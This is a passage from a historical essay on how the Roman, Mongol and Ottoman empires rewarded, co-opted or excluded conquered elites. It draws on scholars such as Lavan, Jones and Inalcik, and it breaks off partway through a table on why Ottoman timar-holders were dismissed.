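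Both readings fit some of the evidence. Many communities stopped fighting once they could have citizenship, which is consistent with Brunt's reading, but a losing side often accepts terms it did not go to war for. The Samnites of the southern Apennines held out much longer than most, so the allies may not all have wanted the same thing.

The disagreement affects the case for inclusion. If Brunt is right, Rome could have avoided a terrible war by granting citizenship in 91 BC, since it did so anyway within four years. If Mouritsen is right, an earlier offer might not have prevented the war, and citizenship was a way of absorbing people Rome had already beaten.

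By comparison, the leaders of the Latin towns already had a route to citizenship, and nearly all the towns stayed loyal. Coşkun thinks the concessions of the 120s were probably the main reason. But many Latins descended from colonists whom Rome had settled on confiscated Italian land. They might have sided with Rome anyway, since they could have lost their farms if the rebels won.

Citizenship did not protect the Samnites for long. Many joined the losing side in the civil war that followed, and in 82 BC the victorious general, Sulla, massacred several thousand prisoners, many of them Samnites.

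### Claudius and the Gallic nobles

Julius Caesar conquered most of Gaul in the 50s BC. By his own account, he executed the entire council of the Veneti, a people of Brittany, and sold the rest of the population as slaves. After he defeated the last great Gallic coalition at Alesia in 52 BC, he gave each of his soldiers a captive as loot. But he held back the prisoners from two powerful peoples, the Aedui and the Arverni, hoping to use them to regain their states, and returned about 20,000 of them.

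A century later, some leading men of this part of Gaul, which the Romans called Gallia Comata ("long-haired Gaul"), asked for the right to hold public office in Rome, which would let them enter the Senate. They were already citizens, and scholars disagree about what had kept them out. According to Roux's *Tacitus Annals XI.23-24*, André Chastagnol held that they had a limited form of citizenship that excluded office, while many English-speaking scholars think the barrier was social.

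The emperor Claudius took up their request in AD 48. Tacitus, in *Admitting Provincials to the Senate, 48 CE*, reports the objections and his reply. The objectors argued that Italy could still supply its own senators and that rich Gauls would crowd out the old noble families and the poorer senators from Latium. They pointed out that the Gauls' grandfathers and great-grandfathers had fought Caesar at Alesia. They said the Gauls could keep their citizenship but should not degrade the honours of the Senate.

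Claudius replied with a general argument for absorbing former enemies:

- Rome had always promoted outsiders. His own family had come from elsewhere, and so had several kings of Rome.
- Athens and Sparta were strong in war but came to ruin because they treated the people they conquered as aliens. Romulus, the legendary founder of Rome, fought several peoples and made them citizens on the same day.
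- Other Italians had also been Rome's enemies. The Samnites had once humiliated a Roman army, and Rome had given hostages to the Etruscans.
- The Gauls had kept the peace since Caesar's conquest, and it was better for them to bring their wealth to Rome than to keep it to themselves.
- Every old custom was new once.

The Senate agreed, and the Aedui were the first to benefit.

Part of Claudius's actual speech survives on a bronze tablet from Lyon. In *Speech to the Senate, from Lugdunum (Lyons) 48 CE*, he discusses Rome's foreign kings and constitutional changes at length. He praises earlier emperors for admitting to the Senate "good and wealthy men" from towns across the empire. He contrasts the Gauls' ten years of war against Caesar with a hundred years of loyalty, and recalls that they stayed peaceful while his father was fighting in Germany, even though his father was also taking a census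 of them.

The contrast with Athens and Sparta doesn't appear in the surviving text of Claudius's speech. Malloch, in *Tacitus and the Speech of Claudius on the Tabula Lugdunensis*, estimates that about half of the tablet is missing, so Claudius may have used the comparison or Tacitus may have added it. Malloch thinks Tacitus reworked the speech freely but kept its main ideas. Others have accused Tacitus of inventing nearly all of his version.

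The comparison of Athens and Sparta with Rome is weak evidence, whoever thought of it. An advocate chose all three cities, two that had lost their power and one that was still winning. Athens and Sparta also differed from Rome in many other ways, including the size of their populations.

The claim about Gallic loyalty is weaker still. Julius Florus and Julius Sacrovir, Gallic nobles with Roman citizenship, led a revolt in AD 21, only 27 years before the speech. Sacrovir was one of the Aedui. Roux notes that neither version of the speech mentions them. The objectors could have used Sacrovir to argue that citizenship had not made the Gauls loyal. Claudius could have answered that a noble who cannot rise any further has less to lose by rebelling.

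The decision may not have changed much in practice. *Composition of the Senate, A.D. 68–235* (Hammond 1957) cites a count that found no senator from the Aedui until the reign of Trajan, which began fifty years later. The same count found 15 senators of provincial origin under Claudius and 42 under his successor, Nero. *The Imperial Senate* records only four senators from the 64 communities of Gallia Comata up to the third century. Few inscriptions survive from the region, so the true number was probably higher.

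The speech was still valuable to the Gallic nobility. *The bronze inscription of the emperor Claudius' speech* argues that the provincial elites had the tablet made themselves and displayed it prominently to serve their own interests. Anyone who saw it would learn that the emperor had sided with the elites.

### How many provincials became citizens

In 212 or early 213 the emperor Caracalla gave citizenship to all, or nearly all, of the free people in the empire. Historians long assumed that this made little difference because so many provincials were citizens already. They had no reliable way to check how many were, because names on inscriptions give only some idea of who was a citizen, and most people never had their names inscribed.

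Lavan's 2016 article instead models the number of Roman citizens for every year from AD 14 to 212, accounting for births, deaths, migration and new citizens from each source. People could become citizens in only five main ways: by serving in the army, holding office in a Latin town, receiving an individual grant from the emperor, belonging to a community that received a grant, or being freed from slavery by a citizen.

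The model needs about forty numbers, and historians don't know most of them, so Lavan gave each one a lowest and highest plausible value. Slaves, for example, could make up 6% to 20% of the provincial population. Citizens make up 7% of the free provincial population in 212 if every number is set to produce the fewest citizens, and 85% if every number is set to produce the most.

That range is too wide to be much use, but the extremes are very unlikely because dozens of separate guesses would all have to be wrong in the same direction. Lavan therefore used a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picked a random value for each number from within its range, ran the model, and repeated this 50,000 times. In 95% of the runs, between 15% and 33% of free provincials were citizens in 212, and the median was 23%.

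The answer depends on Lavan's ranges, which are judgements. But he made them generous and treated the extreme values as no less likely than the middle ones, which widens the spread of results. If he is wrong, he has probably overestimated the number of citizens. His main conclusion, that no more than about a third of free provincials were citizens before Caracalla's grant, looks fairly safe.

Even these figures overstate how many conquered people Rome had included. Many of the roughly two million citizens in the provinces in AD 14 were Italian settlers or their descendants. In Lavan's single best estimate, the provinces had ten million citizens by 212, while their total population had grown by about 30%. If those two million had grown at the same rate, their descendants would account for about a quarter of the ten million. Freed slaves and their descendants account for another part of the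 ten million. Rome or its slave traders had captured many of those people or their parents.

The army did less to spread citizenship than historians used to think. In *The Army and the Spread of Roman Citizenship* (2019), Lavan estimates that 0.9 to 1.6 million soldiers and their children gained citizenship between AD 14 and 212. That is roughly 4,500 to 8,000 people a year, in provinces with some 40 to 60 million inhabitants.

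Citizenship also did not spread steadily towards a universal grant. In most of Lavan's simulations, its spread slowed in the second century, mainly because veterans' children no longer received it and emperors promoted fewer communities. In *Quantifying the spread of Roman citizenship in the province of Asia*, Lavan (2021) used lists of officials and delegates to track the share of citizens in several cities in Asia, a Roman province that covered what is now western Turkey and some nearby Greek islands. The share may have risen in Ephesos, but it stagnated in Chios, Herakleia Salbake and Phokaia, and may have fallen in Kyzikos and Laodikeia.

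Lavan gives three reasons for this. Emperors were making fewer grants, new families without citizenship kept rising into the local upper class, and under Roman law the child of a citizen and a non-citizen usually did not inherit citizenship. A city could therefore lose citizens through mixed marriages unless Rome kept creating new ones.

Rome was generous compared with a conqueror who barred all provincials from citizenship, and citizenship reached far beyond the 1–2% who ran the towns. But for two centuries most free provincials did not have it, and the routes to it favoured people who were useful to Rome. In about AD 155 Aelius Aristides, a Greek orator who was himself a citizen, praised Rome for making citizens of the more accomplished, noble and powerful people everywhere and subjects of the rest.

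The empire was fairly stable in the first two centuries AD, when most of its people were not citizens. Mass citizenship therefore can't have caused that stability, but granting citizenship to the elite and the soldiers might have.

Caracalla's motives are unclear. Cassius Dio, a senator who detested him, wrote that the emperor wanted more people to pay the taxes that fell only on citizens. Historians also disagree about how much the grant was worth by then. Coşkun thinks that citizenship had lost much of its value, because its privileges had eroded and more people had it. Lavan replies that the evidence for the lost privileges is weak, and that citizenship was not common, since at least two-thirds of free provincials lacked it.

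### Arminius and the ruling class of Judaea

Arminius, who destroyed three legions in AD 9, had received more from Rome than most provincials did. *The Imperial Senate* notes that Augustus had given him citizenship and equestrian rank. He had also led men of his own people, the Cherusci, in Roman service, and Varus, the Roman commander in Germany, trusted him. According to Roman accounts, another Cheruscan noble, Segestes, warned Varus about the plot, but Varus didn't believe him.

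Arminius's brother Flavus had also served in the Roman army, but he stayed loyal and fought against his own people. Rome later made his son king of the Cherusci. Both brothers had accepted Rome's rewards and only one rebelled, so citizenship and rank alone can't explain their choices. Arminius also had an opportunity to rebel that few provincial senators would have had, because he was at home among armed followers in a region that Rome had only just begun to tax.

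*The Imperial Senate* treats Arminius as an exception and argues that citizenship usually strengthened loyalty. This may be right, but loyal men were far more likely to leave inscriptions recording their careers. Lavan points out that Roman citizens led many of the provincial revolts of the first century.

Rome took direct control of Judaea in AD 6, after deposing one of Herod's sons, and relied on rich landowners and the families of the high priests to keep order. The province revolted in AD 66. Martin Goodman argued in *The Ruling Class of Judaea* (1987) that Rome had chosen the wrong people, because these men had never had much local authority. Herod had destroyed the previous royal family and brought in high priests from outside Judaea, and Roman governors went on choosing from the circle he had created. The Romans assumed that wealthy men would command respect, as they did in other provinces,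 but Goodman argued that wealth alone did not bring respect in Judaea.

The crisis of 66 fits his argument well. The governor, Gessius Florus, took money from the Temple treasury in Jerusalem, and people in the crowd mocked him. He ordered the city's leaders to hand over the culprits. When they could not or would not, he turned his troops on the population. The historian Josephus writes that Florus even flogged and crucified Jews of equestrian rank, so their high status did not protect them.

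Members of the ruling class then joined the revolt. Eleazar, the son of a former high priest, persuaded the priests to stop the daily sacrifices for the emperor, which amounted to a declaration of war. Goodman argues that these men had lost Rome's confidence and could keep their position only by leading the rebels. Like Lugard's appointed chiefs in eastern Nigeria, they held power because an empire had picked them, and they were little use to the empire once people stopped obeying them.

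Other historians put more weight on the brutality of Florus and earlier governors, on religious hopes, or on fighting between Jews and their Greek neighbours. Nearly all the evidence comes from Josephus, a priest and rebel general who went over to the Romans. He had good reason to blame the war on extremists and play down the role of men like him. Rome also promoted favoured families in other provinces without provoking a revolt on this scale, so a weak elite is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

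Roman troops destroyed Jerusalem and the Temple in AD 70. Josephus counts 97,000 captives in the war, many of whom were sold as slaves or died in the arena. Rome let the office of high priest lapse instead of looking for better candidates, and stationed a legion in the ruins of the city. *The Imperial Senate* lists some men from the province who reached equestrian rank, but no senators.

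## Rewarding surrender and punishing resistance: the Mongols

The Mongols offered terms before the fighting started, whereas Rome usually offered citizenship to people it had already conquered. A ruler who submitted to the Mongols could generally keep his throne, but one who resisted risked losing his life, his family and his cities.

Genghis Khan united the peoples of the Mongolian steppe in 1206. By the end of the century his descendants ruled China, Iran, Central Asia and the western steppe, and took tribute from the princes of Rus, the lands that later became Russia, Ukraine and Belarus. The Mongols could defeat almost any army they met. But they were few and mostly herders, so they needed others to count and tax the populations they conquered.

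### Why the threat and the offer depended on each other

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a prince values his independence at 100 and life as a Mongol vassal at 50, and thinks he has a 30% chance of holding out. If the Mongols let defeated princes retire to an estate, which he values at 30, resisting is worth 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 30 = 51, so he fights. If they kill defeated princes, resisting is worth only 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 0 = 30, so he submits.

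He also has to believe that the Mongols will spare him if he surrenders. If he thinks there is an even chance that they will kill him anyway, submitting is worth only 25, and he fights. Massacres made the offer more attractive, but only as long as the Mongols usually kept their word to people who accepted it.

Every surrender also made the next siege easier. Ata-Malik Juvaini, a Persian official who served the Mongols and wrote a history of their conquests, describes Genghis driving a large levy from Bukhara towards Samarkand in 1220. Genghis left villages alone if they submitted and sent troops to besiege the places that resisted.

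Genghis did not reward every defector. *The Objects of Loyalty in the Early Mongol Empire* (Jones, 2021) discusses several stories from the *Secret History of the Mongols*, a Mongol chronicle. In one, a groom robs his defeated master and goes over to Genghis, who kills the groom. In another, Genghis praises and recruits a man who had fought on to let his lord escape. The chronicle promotes loyalty to Genghis's own family, so these stories may be too neat. But rewarding loyalty to a former master and punishing betrayal made sense for a conqueror who was about to employ many of his enemies' former servants.

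### What a submitting ruler owed

In 1267 Genghis's grandson Kublai, the Great Khan, sent a list of demands to the king of Dai Viet in what is now northern Vietnam. The king had to:

- come to court in person
- send sons or younger brothers as hostages
- register his population
- supply troops
- pay taxes
- accept a resident governor.

The Mongols did not always insist on every demand, but they cared a great deal about rulers coming to court in person. Ögedei, Genghis's son and successor, was frustrated that his general Chormaghun had not sent him any local rulers from the west. According to Jones, another official, Chin Temür, won the governorship of Khorasan in north-eastern Iran partly by sending Ögedei several lords who had surrendered. A ruler who made the journey put himself in the khan's power. The Mongols killed Prince Mikhail of Chernigov after he refused to perform a Mongol ritual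 at the khan's court in 1246.

The kings of Dai Viet sent tribute but refused to come to Kublai's court. His armies invaded twice in the 1280s and failed both times, so the threat of punishment was less credible in hot, wet country where Mongol cavalry fought badly.

### The Uyghurs and Khwarazm

The Uyghurs ruled a kingdom of oasis towns in what is now Xinjiang, as vassals of the Qara Khitai, a Central Asian empire. In 1209 their ruler, Barchuq, killed the Qara Khitai overseer and sent envoys to Genghis. The Encyclopaedia Iranica records that Barchuq submitted in person two years later and joined the Mongol armies in 1218.

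Jones treats Barchuq as a model vassal. Barchuq sent gold brocade and damask every year and supported at least three of Genghis's campaigns. In return, Genghis called him a fifth son and promised him a daughter in marriage.

The Mongols had no script of their own and adopted the Uyghur one. Uyghur scribes, tutors and officials then found work across the empire, so submission gave the educated elite of a small kingdom far more posts than before.

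Individual rulers were less secure. In the early 1250s an informer accused Barchuq's son, who then ruled the Uyghurs, of plotting to massacre Muslims. The Great Khan Möngke ordered the Uyghur ruler's execution, and the ruler's brother carried it out and succeeded him. With a replacement at hand, Möngke could punish a vassal and still keep the arrangement, as in Padró i Miquel and Yared's model.

Khwarazm was a much larger state that controlled most of Iran and the cities of Transoxiana, north of the river Oxus. In 1218 one of its governors killed a caravan of merchants under Mongol protection. The shah, Muhammad II, then executed an envoy Genghis had sent to demand redress. Genghis invaded in 1219 and took Bukhara, Samarkand and the capital, Gurganj, within two years. Muhammad fled and died on an island in the Caspian Sea.

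Even in this war, the Mongols treated parts of the elite differently, sparing clerics who could keep order and killing soldiers who might fight for the shah again. In Juvaini's account of Samarkand, the chief judge and the senior religious leader arranged the surrender. The Mongols let them and more than 50,000 people under their protection stay in their homes while soldiers looted the city. After storming the citadel, they gave the Turkish soldiers Mongol haircuts to calm their fears, then killed more than 30,000 of them, along with their commanders. They took 30,000 craftsmen and a similar number of young men for labour and war, and charged the remaining inhabitants 200,000 dinars for permission to go home.

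Submitting as Barchuq did might not have saved Muhammad. Barchuq wanted protection from an overlord he already resented, whereas Muhammad had no overlord and a large army. Genghis might not have left such a powerful vassal in place for long.

### How many people the Mongols killed

Juvaini reports that a count of the dead at Merv, in what is now Turkmenistan, came to more than 1.3 million. Another writer put the toll at Herat at 1.6 million. These cities could hardly have fed so many people, even with refugees from the countryside. At Gurganj, Juvaini writes, each soldier had to execute 24 people, which would come to 1.2 million deaths if there were 50,000 soldiers. Juvaini heard a total for the city that he didn't believe, so he left it out.

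Survivors had reason to exaggerate the killing to convey its horror, and the Mongols had reason to exaggerate it to frighten the next city. But the physical destruction suggests that the killing was on a huge scale. Balkh, in northern Afghanistan, was still in ruins when the traveller Ibn Battuta passed through more than a century later, and Merv had no new town for almost two hundred years. Other places recovered faster. Juvaini claimed in the 1250s that no town in the Islamic world could compare with Bukhara, though he worked for the Mongols and had an interest in praising them.

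The reported totals are too unreliable to use in any calculation. But princes had to act on what they heard, so an inflated figure could frighten them as much as an accurate one.

### Exceptions to the offer

Surrender didn't always save a city. Merv's governor surrendered in 1221 after Genghis's son Tolui promised him safety, but the Mongols killed nearly everyone except some craftsmen.

Balkh is less clear. Juvaini writes that its leading men submitted and that Genghis killed the population anyway. But a Chinese Daoist's party, passing through in 1222, heard that the people had recently rebelled. If so, the Mongols may have been punishing a revolt rather than breaking a promise.

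Genghis faced the commitment problem because he was moving fast and could not garrison every town behind him. A town that had surrendered could rejoin the enemy once he left, which gave him a reason to break his word.

Resistance wasn't always fatal either. In the early 1230s the military dictator of Goryeo, the kingdom that ruled Korea, had the Mongol overseers murdered and moved the court to an island. He offered tribute but refused to accept new overseers or send royal hostages. Mongol armies ravaged the mainland on and off for almost thirty years. Yet when the crown prince submitted in 1259, his family kept the throne, and his son later married one of Kublai's daughters.

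The timing helped, because Möngke had just died and Kublai badly needed allies for the coming fight with his brother over the succession. The Mongols also restored the royal family of Dali to local power after conquering the kingdom, in south-western China, in the 1250s. This helped them advance further south.

### The guard and the overseer

*Mongol Imperial Institutions* (Biran and Kim, 2023) traces the empire's royal guard and resident governors back to the Mongols' steppe traditions. The guard, or *keshig*, had 10,000 men by 1206, many of them sons of Genghis's commanders. Sons of vassal rulers also served. Guardsmen protected the khan's tent in shifts and worked in his household.

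A son in the guard was a hostage for his father's good behaviour, but he was also training for office. The khan could watch him for years before making him a commander or a governor. Unlike most provincial senators in Rome, a prince in the guard might go home to rule. Several kings of Goryeo grew up partly at the Mongol court and returned with Mongol wives.

The Mongols called the resident governor a *darughachi*. Jones describes him as the link between the empire and rulers who had submitted. Local officials reported to him and handed over their taxes, and he often had soldiers. The post probably came from the Qara Khitai, whose overseer had been killed by Barchuq. In Rus and the Uyghur lands, the governor was often the only Mongol representative in the area.

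The governor gave the khan a second source of information about what a local ruler was doing, which eased the principal-agent problem. But the khan also needed someone to watch the governor, so Ögedei assigned a member of his own household as Chin Temür's partner. Ögedei also sometimes sent out a new governor before the old one had left, which led to violence. Jones thinks the confusion helped keep officials loyal, because they often had to travel back to Karakorum, the capital, to defend their positions, though this probably did little for the people who had to deal with two rival governors.

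Ordinary people sometimes attacked these officials. In 1262 townspeople in Vladimir, Suzdal and other cities of Rus killed many of the Mongol governors, but Jones notes that the princes did not back the townspeople.

An uprising in Bukhara in 1238–39 shows even more clearly how the elite's interests could differ from everyone else's. A sieve-maker named Mahmud Tarabi, who claimed magical powers, took over the city and let his followers plunder the rich. Some notables escaped and gathered Mongol troops to retake it. Tarabi died in the first battle, but his followers won it, and villagers hunted down fleeing tax collectors and landowners. A larger Mongol army then killed about 20,000 people, by Juvaini's count, and prepared to massacre the rest.

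Mahmud Yalavach, a Muslim from Khwarazm who governed the region for the Mongols, persuaded the commanders to ask Ögedei first, and Ögedei spared the city. Having a Muslim governor probably saved thousands of lives in Bukhara, but he was also responsible for the taxes its people had to pay. Juvaini, who despised the rebels, gives only the elite's side of the story.

### The princes of Rus

The Mongols conquered Rus between 1237 and 1240 but did not settle there. The khans of the Golden Horde ruled from the steppe and left the princes in place. Each prince needed a patent from the khan to rule, and rivals travelled to the Horde with gifts to compete for the most valuable patent, which made its holder grand prince of Vladimir.

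The competition gave the princes a reason to inform on each other and to collect the khan's tribute. In 1327 the people of Tver rose against a Mongol force in their city. Ivan I of Moscow joined the army that devastated Tver and later obtained the patent as grand prince. By then the princes were collecting the tribute themselves, and the resident governors were disappearing from most of Rus.

This arrangement required few resources from the Horde, and Moscow did not finally throw off the Horde's authority until 1480, some 240 years after the conquest. But it also helped Moscow become the Horde's successor, because Moscow's princes kept part of the tribute they collected and used Mongol support against their neighbours. In 1552 their descendant Ivan IV conquered Kazan.

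The forests of Rus were also poor pasture and produced less revenue than Iran or China. The khans might have ruled more directly if the land had been worth more to them, so the merits of the arrangement don't fully explain how long it lasted.

### Persian administrators in Iran

Kublai's brother Hülegü conquered Baghdad in 1258, killed the last Abbasid caliph and founded the Ilkhanate, the Mongol state in Iran. He and his successors relied on Persian families who had kept accounts for earlier rulers. Juvaini became governor of Baghdad, and his brother Shams al-Din was chief minister for about twenty years.

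Their power earned them enemies. When Hülegü's son Abaqa had Juvaini investigated for embezzlement, one of Hülegü's widows interceded and saved his life, as Jones recounts. A later khan executed Shams al-Din in 1284, and most of the Ilkhanate's chief ministers died violently. Because the khans depended on these men's knowledge of the finances, they had difficulty telling whether an accusation of theft was true.

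### Southern Chinese under the Yuan

Kublai named his dynasty in China the Yuan and finished conquering the southern Song dynasty in 1279. He was generous to people who changed sides. Lü Wenhuan, a Song general, held the city of Xiangyang through a siege of about five years. After Lü surrendered in 1273, Kublai gave him a command, and Lü helped persuade other Song officers to surrender. The Song court surrendered its capital, Hangzhou, in 1276, and the Mongols did not sack the city.

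Southern landowners mostly kept their estates, but southerners seldom reached high office. The government distinguished between four groups:

- Mongols
- *Semu*, mostly people from Central and western Asia, including Uyghurs and Persians
- *Hanren*, people from northern China, including some who weren't ethnically Chinese
- *Nanren*, people from the former southern Song territories.

From 1315 the government again held civil service examinations. Each group could receive up to 25 degrees in a round, although southerners made up most of the registered population. Mongols and semu also sat easier papers.

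Older histories, following Meng Siming's 1938 study of Yuan society, present this as a rigid hierarchy of four classes. More recent scholars, including Funada Yoshiyuki, have questioned that view. No known law created a single four-class system, and officials used the categories for particular purposes, such as appointments and examinations. The categories did not determine wealth. Some southern landlords were very rich, while some Mongol soldiers were so poor that they sold their children.

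The critics are probably right that "four classes" is too tidy, but the quotas and the shortage of southerners in high office were real. The ranking roughly followed the order in which the peoples came under Mongol rule. The Uyghurs submitted in 1209, northern China fell by 1234, and the south held out until the 1270s. A policy that rewards early surrender will rank the last people conquered lowest, and in this case they were the majority.

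There were exceptions. In 1286 Kublai sent a southern official, Cheng Jufu, to recruit scholars in the south. Cheng brought back Zhao Mengfu, a descendant of the first Song emperor, who rose to a senior post in the imperial academy. Other southerners turned the Mongols down. *Mongol Loyalty Networks* (Jones, 2023) cites Morris Rossabi's example of painters who refused Kublai's offers out of loyalty to the Song. Refusals explain part of the shortage in the first generation, but they don't explain the quotas of 1315 well.

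### Did exclusion bring down the Yuan?

Revolts spread across central and southern China from 1351, and in 1368 the army of Zhu Yuanzhang, founder of the Ming dynasty, drove the last Yuan emperor out of Beijing. Exclusion could have contributed, because southern families with little share in the government had less reason to defend it, and ambitious men could hope for more from a new dynasty. Liu Ji, a southerner who had passed the Yuan examinations but had a frustrating career, became one of Zhu's chief advisers.

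However, excluded elites did not start the revolts. Zhu was a peasant's son and former monk, and another leading rebel, Zhang Shicheng, was a salt smuggler. Many southern landlords raised militias to fight the rebels, and some scholars refused to serve the Ming out of loyalty to the Yuan. Liu Ji fell out with the government partly because he wanted to suppress the pirate Fang Guozhen, while the government wanted to pardon and co-opt him.

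The dynasty also had other serious problems:

- Succession fights: eight emperors reigned between 1307 and 1333.
- Floods: the Yellow River burst its banks in 1344, and the government conscripted some 150,000 labourers in 1351 to re-route it. Rebels recruited among them.
- Disease: chronicles record repeated epidemics, although historians disagree about whether they were plague.
- Money: the government printed large amounts of paper currency to pay for the river works and the war, and prices soared.

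The historian John Dardess stressed court politics. In the winter of 1354–55 the chief minister, Toghto, was besieging Zhang Shicheng with a large army when the emperor dismissed him. The army broke up, and the government never regained control of the region. Toghto was a Mongol, and he fell because of a rivalry among people who already had power.

Excluding conquered elites probably made the Yuan easier to abandon once it was losing, but floods, inflation and court politics explain much better why the crisis came in the 1350s. Including them did not guarantee survival either. The Ilkhanate put Persians in its highest administrative posts, yet it collapsed after its khan died without an heir in 1335.

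### How the conquerors split

The united empire had broken up long before this. *The Mongol Empire* (Fan, 2021) attributes the breakup to succession crises and competition over resources, which raised tensions among Genghis's descendants until the empire split into several independent states in the 1260s. Economic and social ties between the branches of the family lasted much longer.

Genghis had divided peoples and lands among his relatives, and the family had no settled way to choose a new Great Khan. Möngke, a son of Tolui, took the throne in 1251, although Ögedei's descendants claimed that it belonged to their branch and that Möngke had sworn in writing to keep it there. He then purged them and their allies. After he died in 1259, his brothers Kublai and Ariq Böke fought a civil war. In 1262 Berke, khan of the Golden Horde, attacked Hülegü, who had executed Berke's relatives and taken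 land that Berke's family claimed.

The Mongol princes were fighting over who would lead their own ruling family, so offering more to Uyghurs, Persians or the princes of Rus would not have reconciled them. The empire's methods of including people may even have helped the Mongol princes fight each other. Jones argues that Genghis's new institutions made the empire strong when those institutions worked together, but also let powerful people build their own loyalty networks.

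Troops stationed far from the Great Khan became attached to their commanders and the places where they lived. One garrison force on the borders of India, the Qara'unas, eventually raided Mongol Iran. Marco Polo reported that Kublai moved his garrisons every two years and changed their commanders to prevent this. Jones estimates that the united empire lasted only about fifty years, much less time than the princes of Rus paid tribute to one of its successors.

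## Absorbing elites in stages: the Ottomans

The Ottomans began around 1300 as one of several small Turkish principalities in north-western Anatolia, on the fringe of the Mongol state in Iran. Like the Mongols, they usually let rulers who submitted keep their thrones. The Golden Horde took tribute from the princes of Rus for more than two centuries, but the Ottomans tended to remove a vassal dynasty once they could govern its land themselves. They kept many of the lesser nobles who had served it.

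### From vassal to province

Inalcik (1954), in *Ottoman Methods of Conquest*, described two stages of conquest. The Ottomans first made a neighbouring ruler their vassal, and later removed his dynasty and ruled the country directly.

When Bayezid I became sultan in 1389, his vassals included the Byzantine emperor, the princes of Bulgaria and Serbia, and several Turkish rulers in Anatolia. He annexed many of their lands in quick campaigns, and in Anatolia he tried to replace the native aristocracy with his own slaves. In 1402 the Central Asian conqueror Timur captured him in battle near Ankara and restored several of the Anatolian dynasties.

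Inalcik blames the collapse on Bayezid's haste, and the events of the battle partly support this view. Many soldiers from the annexed principalities deserted to Timur, who had their former lords in his camp. Stefan Lazarević, a Serbian prince whom Bayezid had left in place as a vassal, kept fighting for him. But Timur had beaten most of the armies he met, so he might have won anyway.

Vassal rulers were safest when the sultan had other enemies to worry about. The next sultans annexed more slowly because they had rivals for the throne and feared a crusade from the west and another invasion from the east. Murad II even restored the Serbian state in 1444. Mehmed II, who took Constantinople in 1453, was much less patient. He annexed Serbia in 1459 and Bosnia in 1463, and had the Bosnian king beheaded.

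The Ottomans sometimes promoted relatives of the rulers they had overthrown. Mesih Pasha, probably a nephew of the last Byzantine emperor, converted to Islam and became grand vizier, the sultan's chief minister. *The Ottoman experience* (Greene 2005) gives the example of the Ghawri family, heirs of the Mamluk sultan from whom the Ottomans took Syria and Egypt in 1516–17. The family kept a village in south-eastern Anatolia, and in 1574 one of its members was governor-general of Aleppo. Both men held office as servants of the sultan.

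### The register and the timar

Under direct rule, the sultan paid most of his cavalry with *timars*. A timar was the right to collect taxes from one or more villages in return for military service. When he wasn't on campaign, the holder lived nearby and helped keep order. He didn't own the land, and the sultan could take the timar back.

To hand out the revenue, the government had to know how much there was. Inalcik summarises instructions from 1575 for the survey that produced the tax registers:

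1. The government appointed a commissioner and a clerk.
2. The commissioner called in the timar-holders' documents, including the decrees that proved their rights.
3. He went from village to village, supervised by the local judge, and compared what he found with the previous register. Each timar-holder had to bring him all the adults on his timar.
4. He reported local tax customs, which became the province's tax law once the sultan approved them.
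5. The results went into two books. One listed the taxes due in detail, and the other showed who received the revenue.

A register gave officials in the capital much of the knowledge that had made local lords hard to replace. But the surveyors needed local help to compile it. Christians or recent converts worked as clerks on the Albanian survey of 1431. On the Aegean island of Limnos in 1490, a scribe named Bali explained to the treasury that the islanders didn't keep rams apart from ewes, so lambs were born all year. The peasants agreed to pay one silver coin per sheep if he left the lambs out of the count. Greene takes this as a sign of how closely Ottoman officials attended to local conditions, but Bali also had to rely partly on what the peasants told him.

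The registers also gave timar-holders a stake in the empire. After Timur's victory, men who had received timars from Bayezid could use the records in the Ottoman capital to prove their titles. Inalcik argues that this gave them a strong interest in reuniting the state.

### Conciliation and its limits

The Ottomans called their policy of winning over conquered people *istimalet*, which roughly means accommodation. Bešlija, in *İstimâlet u Historiji Ibrahima Alajbegovića Pečevije*, treats it as a state doctrine for newly won provinces.

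On Limnos, for example, the Ottomans stationed only 19 janissaries, soldiers of the sultan's standing infantry. Several hundred local Christians did most of the defending in return for lower taxes, as they had under the Byzantines. The local nobles, the church and the monasteries kept their holdings.

The historian Heath Lowry studied the island's registers. According to the bookseller Kitapyurdu's online summary of his book, he says the Ottomans made such concessions because they were very short of trained administrators and understood early on that regular taxes were worth more than booty and slaves.

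The Ottomans also took precautions. The sultan could withdraw tax privileges at any time. His troops often demolished fortresses they didn't need, so that local lords could not use them. In one early chronicle, an Ottoman prince has the Christian soldiers in captured European fortresses moved to Anatolia so that they can't cause trouble.

Historians differ on how much the conquest changed rural society. Inalcik thinks the timar system largely preserved the earlier order. *The Social Realities of the Ottoman Conquests in the Balkans* calls the conquest a real social revolution, because the Ottomans turned the estates of lords and many monasteries into timars, or abolished their rights to peasants' labour. These views conflict less than they seem to, because a lord could keep much of his income and still lose much of his power over the peasants, who may have been better off as a result.

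### What became of the Christian nobles

Many timar-holders in the fifteenth-century Balkans were Christians. Inalcik counted them in three areas:

| Area | Year | Christian timar-holders | All timar-holders | Christian share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braničevo, Serbia | 1468 | 62 | 125 | 50% |
| Albania | 1431 | 60 | 335 | 18% |
| Tirhala, Thessaly | 1455 | 36 | 182 | 20% |

These men came from the military gentry of the conquered states. Inalcik thinks the Christian share was higher just after the conquest, which is plausible, though he had no earlier registers to check. Braničevo also had 217 *voynuks*, Christian soldiers whose ancestors had been minor Serbian nobles, along with 503 reservists.

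A Christian could hold a timar without converting, but he could not govern a province. Hamza Bey, a convert from the Kastriotas, one of Albania's greatest families, became governor there. Inalcik finds that the state did not try to make Christian timar-holders convert, even indirectly. But ambitious families had an obvious reason to convert, and by the sixteenth century nearly all the Christian timar-holders had done so. A Christian timar-holder was by then so unusual that he could prompt an official inquiry.

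The voynuks mostly stayed Christian. When the army stopped needing them in the sixteenth century, the government reduced them to ordinary taxpayers. It treated similar groups of Muslim soldiers the same way, so religion was probably not the reason. But the Ottomans confirmed Bosnian nobles in their hereditary estates, and the nobles' descendants, who gradually became Muslims, kept the land until the twentieth century.

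The greatest families lost the most under the new system, and Inalcik blames these losses for the long revolt in Albania. Its most famous leader was Skanderbeg, another member of the Kastriota family. He had trained at the sultan's court and served in the Ottoman army, but he deserted in 1443 and fought the Ottomans until he died in 1468. Lesser nobles had much less to lose, and the sultan could protect their small estates better than a weak local prince. The Ottomans offered them timars, which won over many of the soldiers a great lord would have needed for a revolt.

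### Why timar-holders lost their estates

A noble who accepted a timar was now an official whom the sultan could dismiss. Şimşir (2026), in *Causes Behind the Dismissal of Ottoman Timar Holders*, examined registers covering 406 estates in the Balkans in the mid-fifteenth century. They give reasons why 102 holders, both Muslim and Christian, lost their timars:

| Reason | Holders |
|---|---|
| Failed in military duty | 32 |
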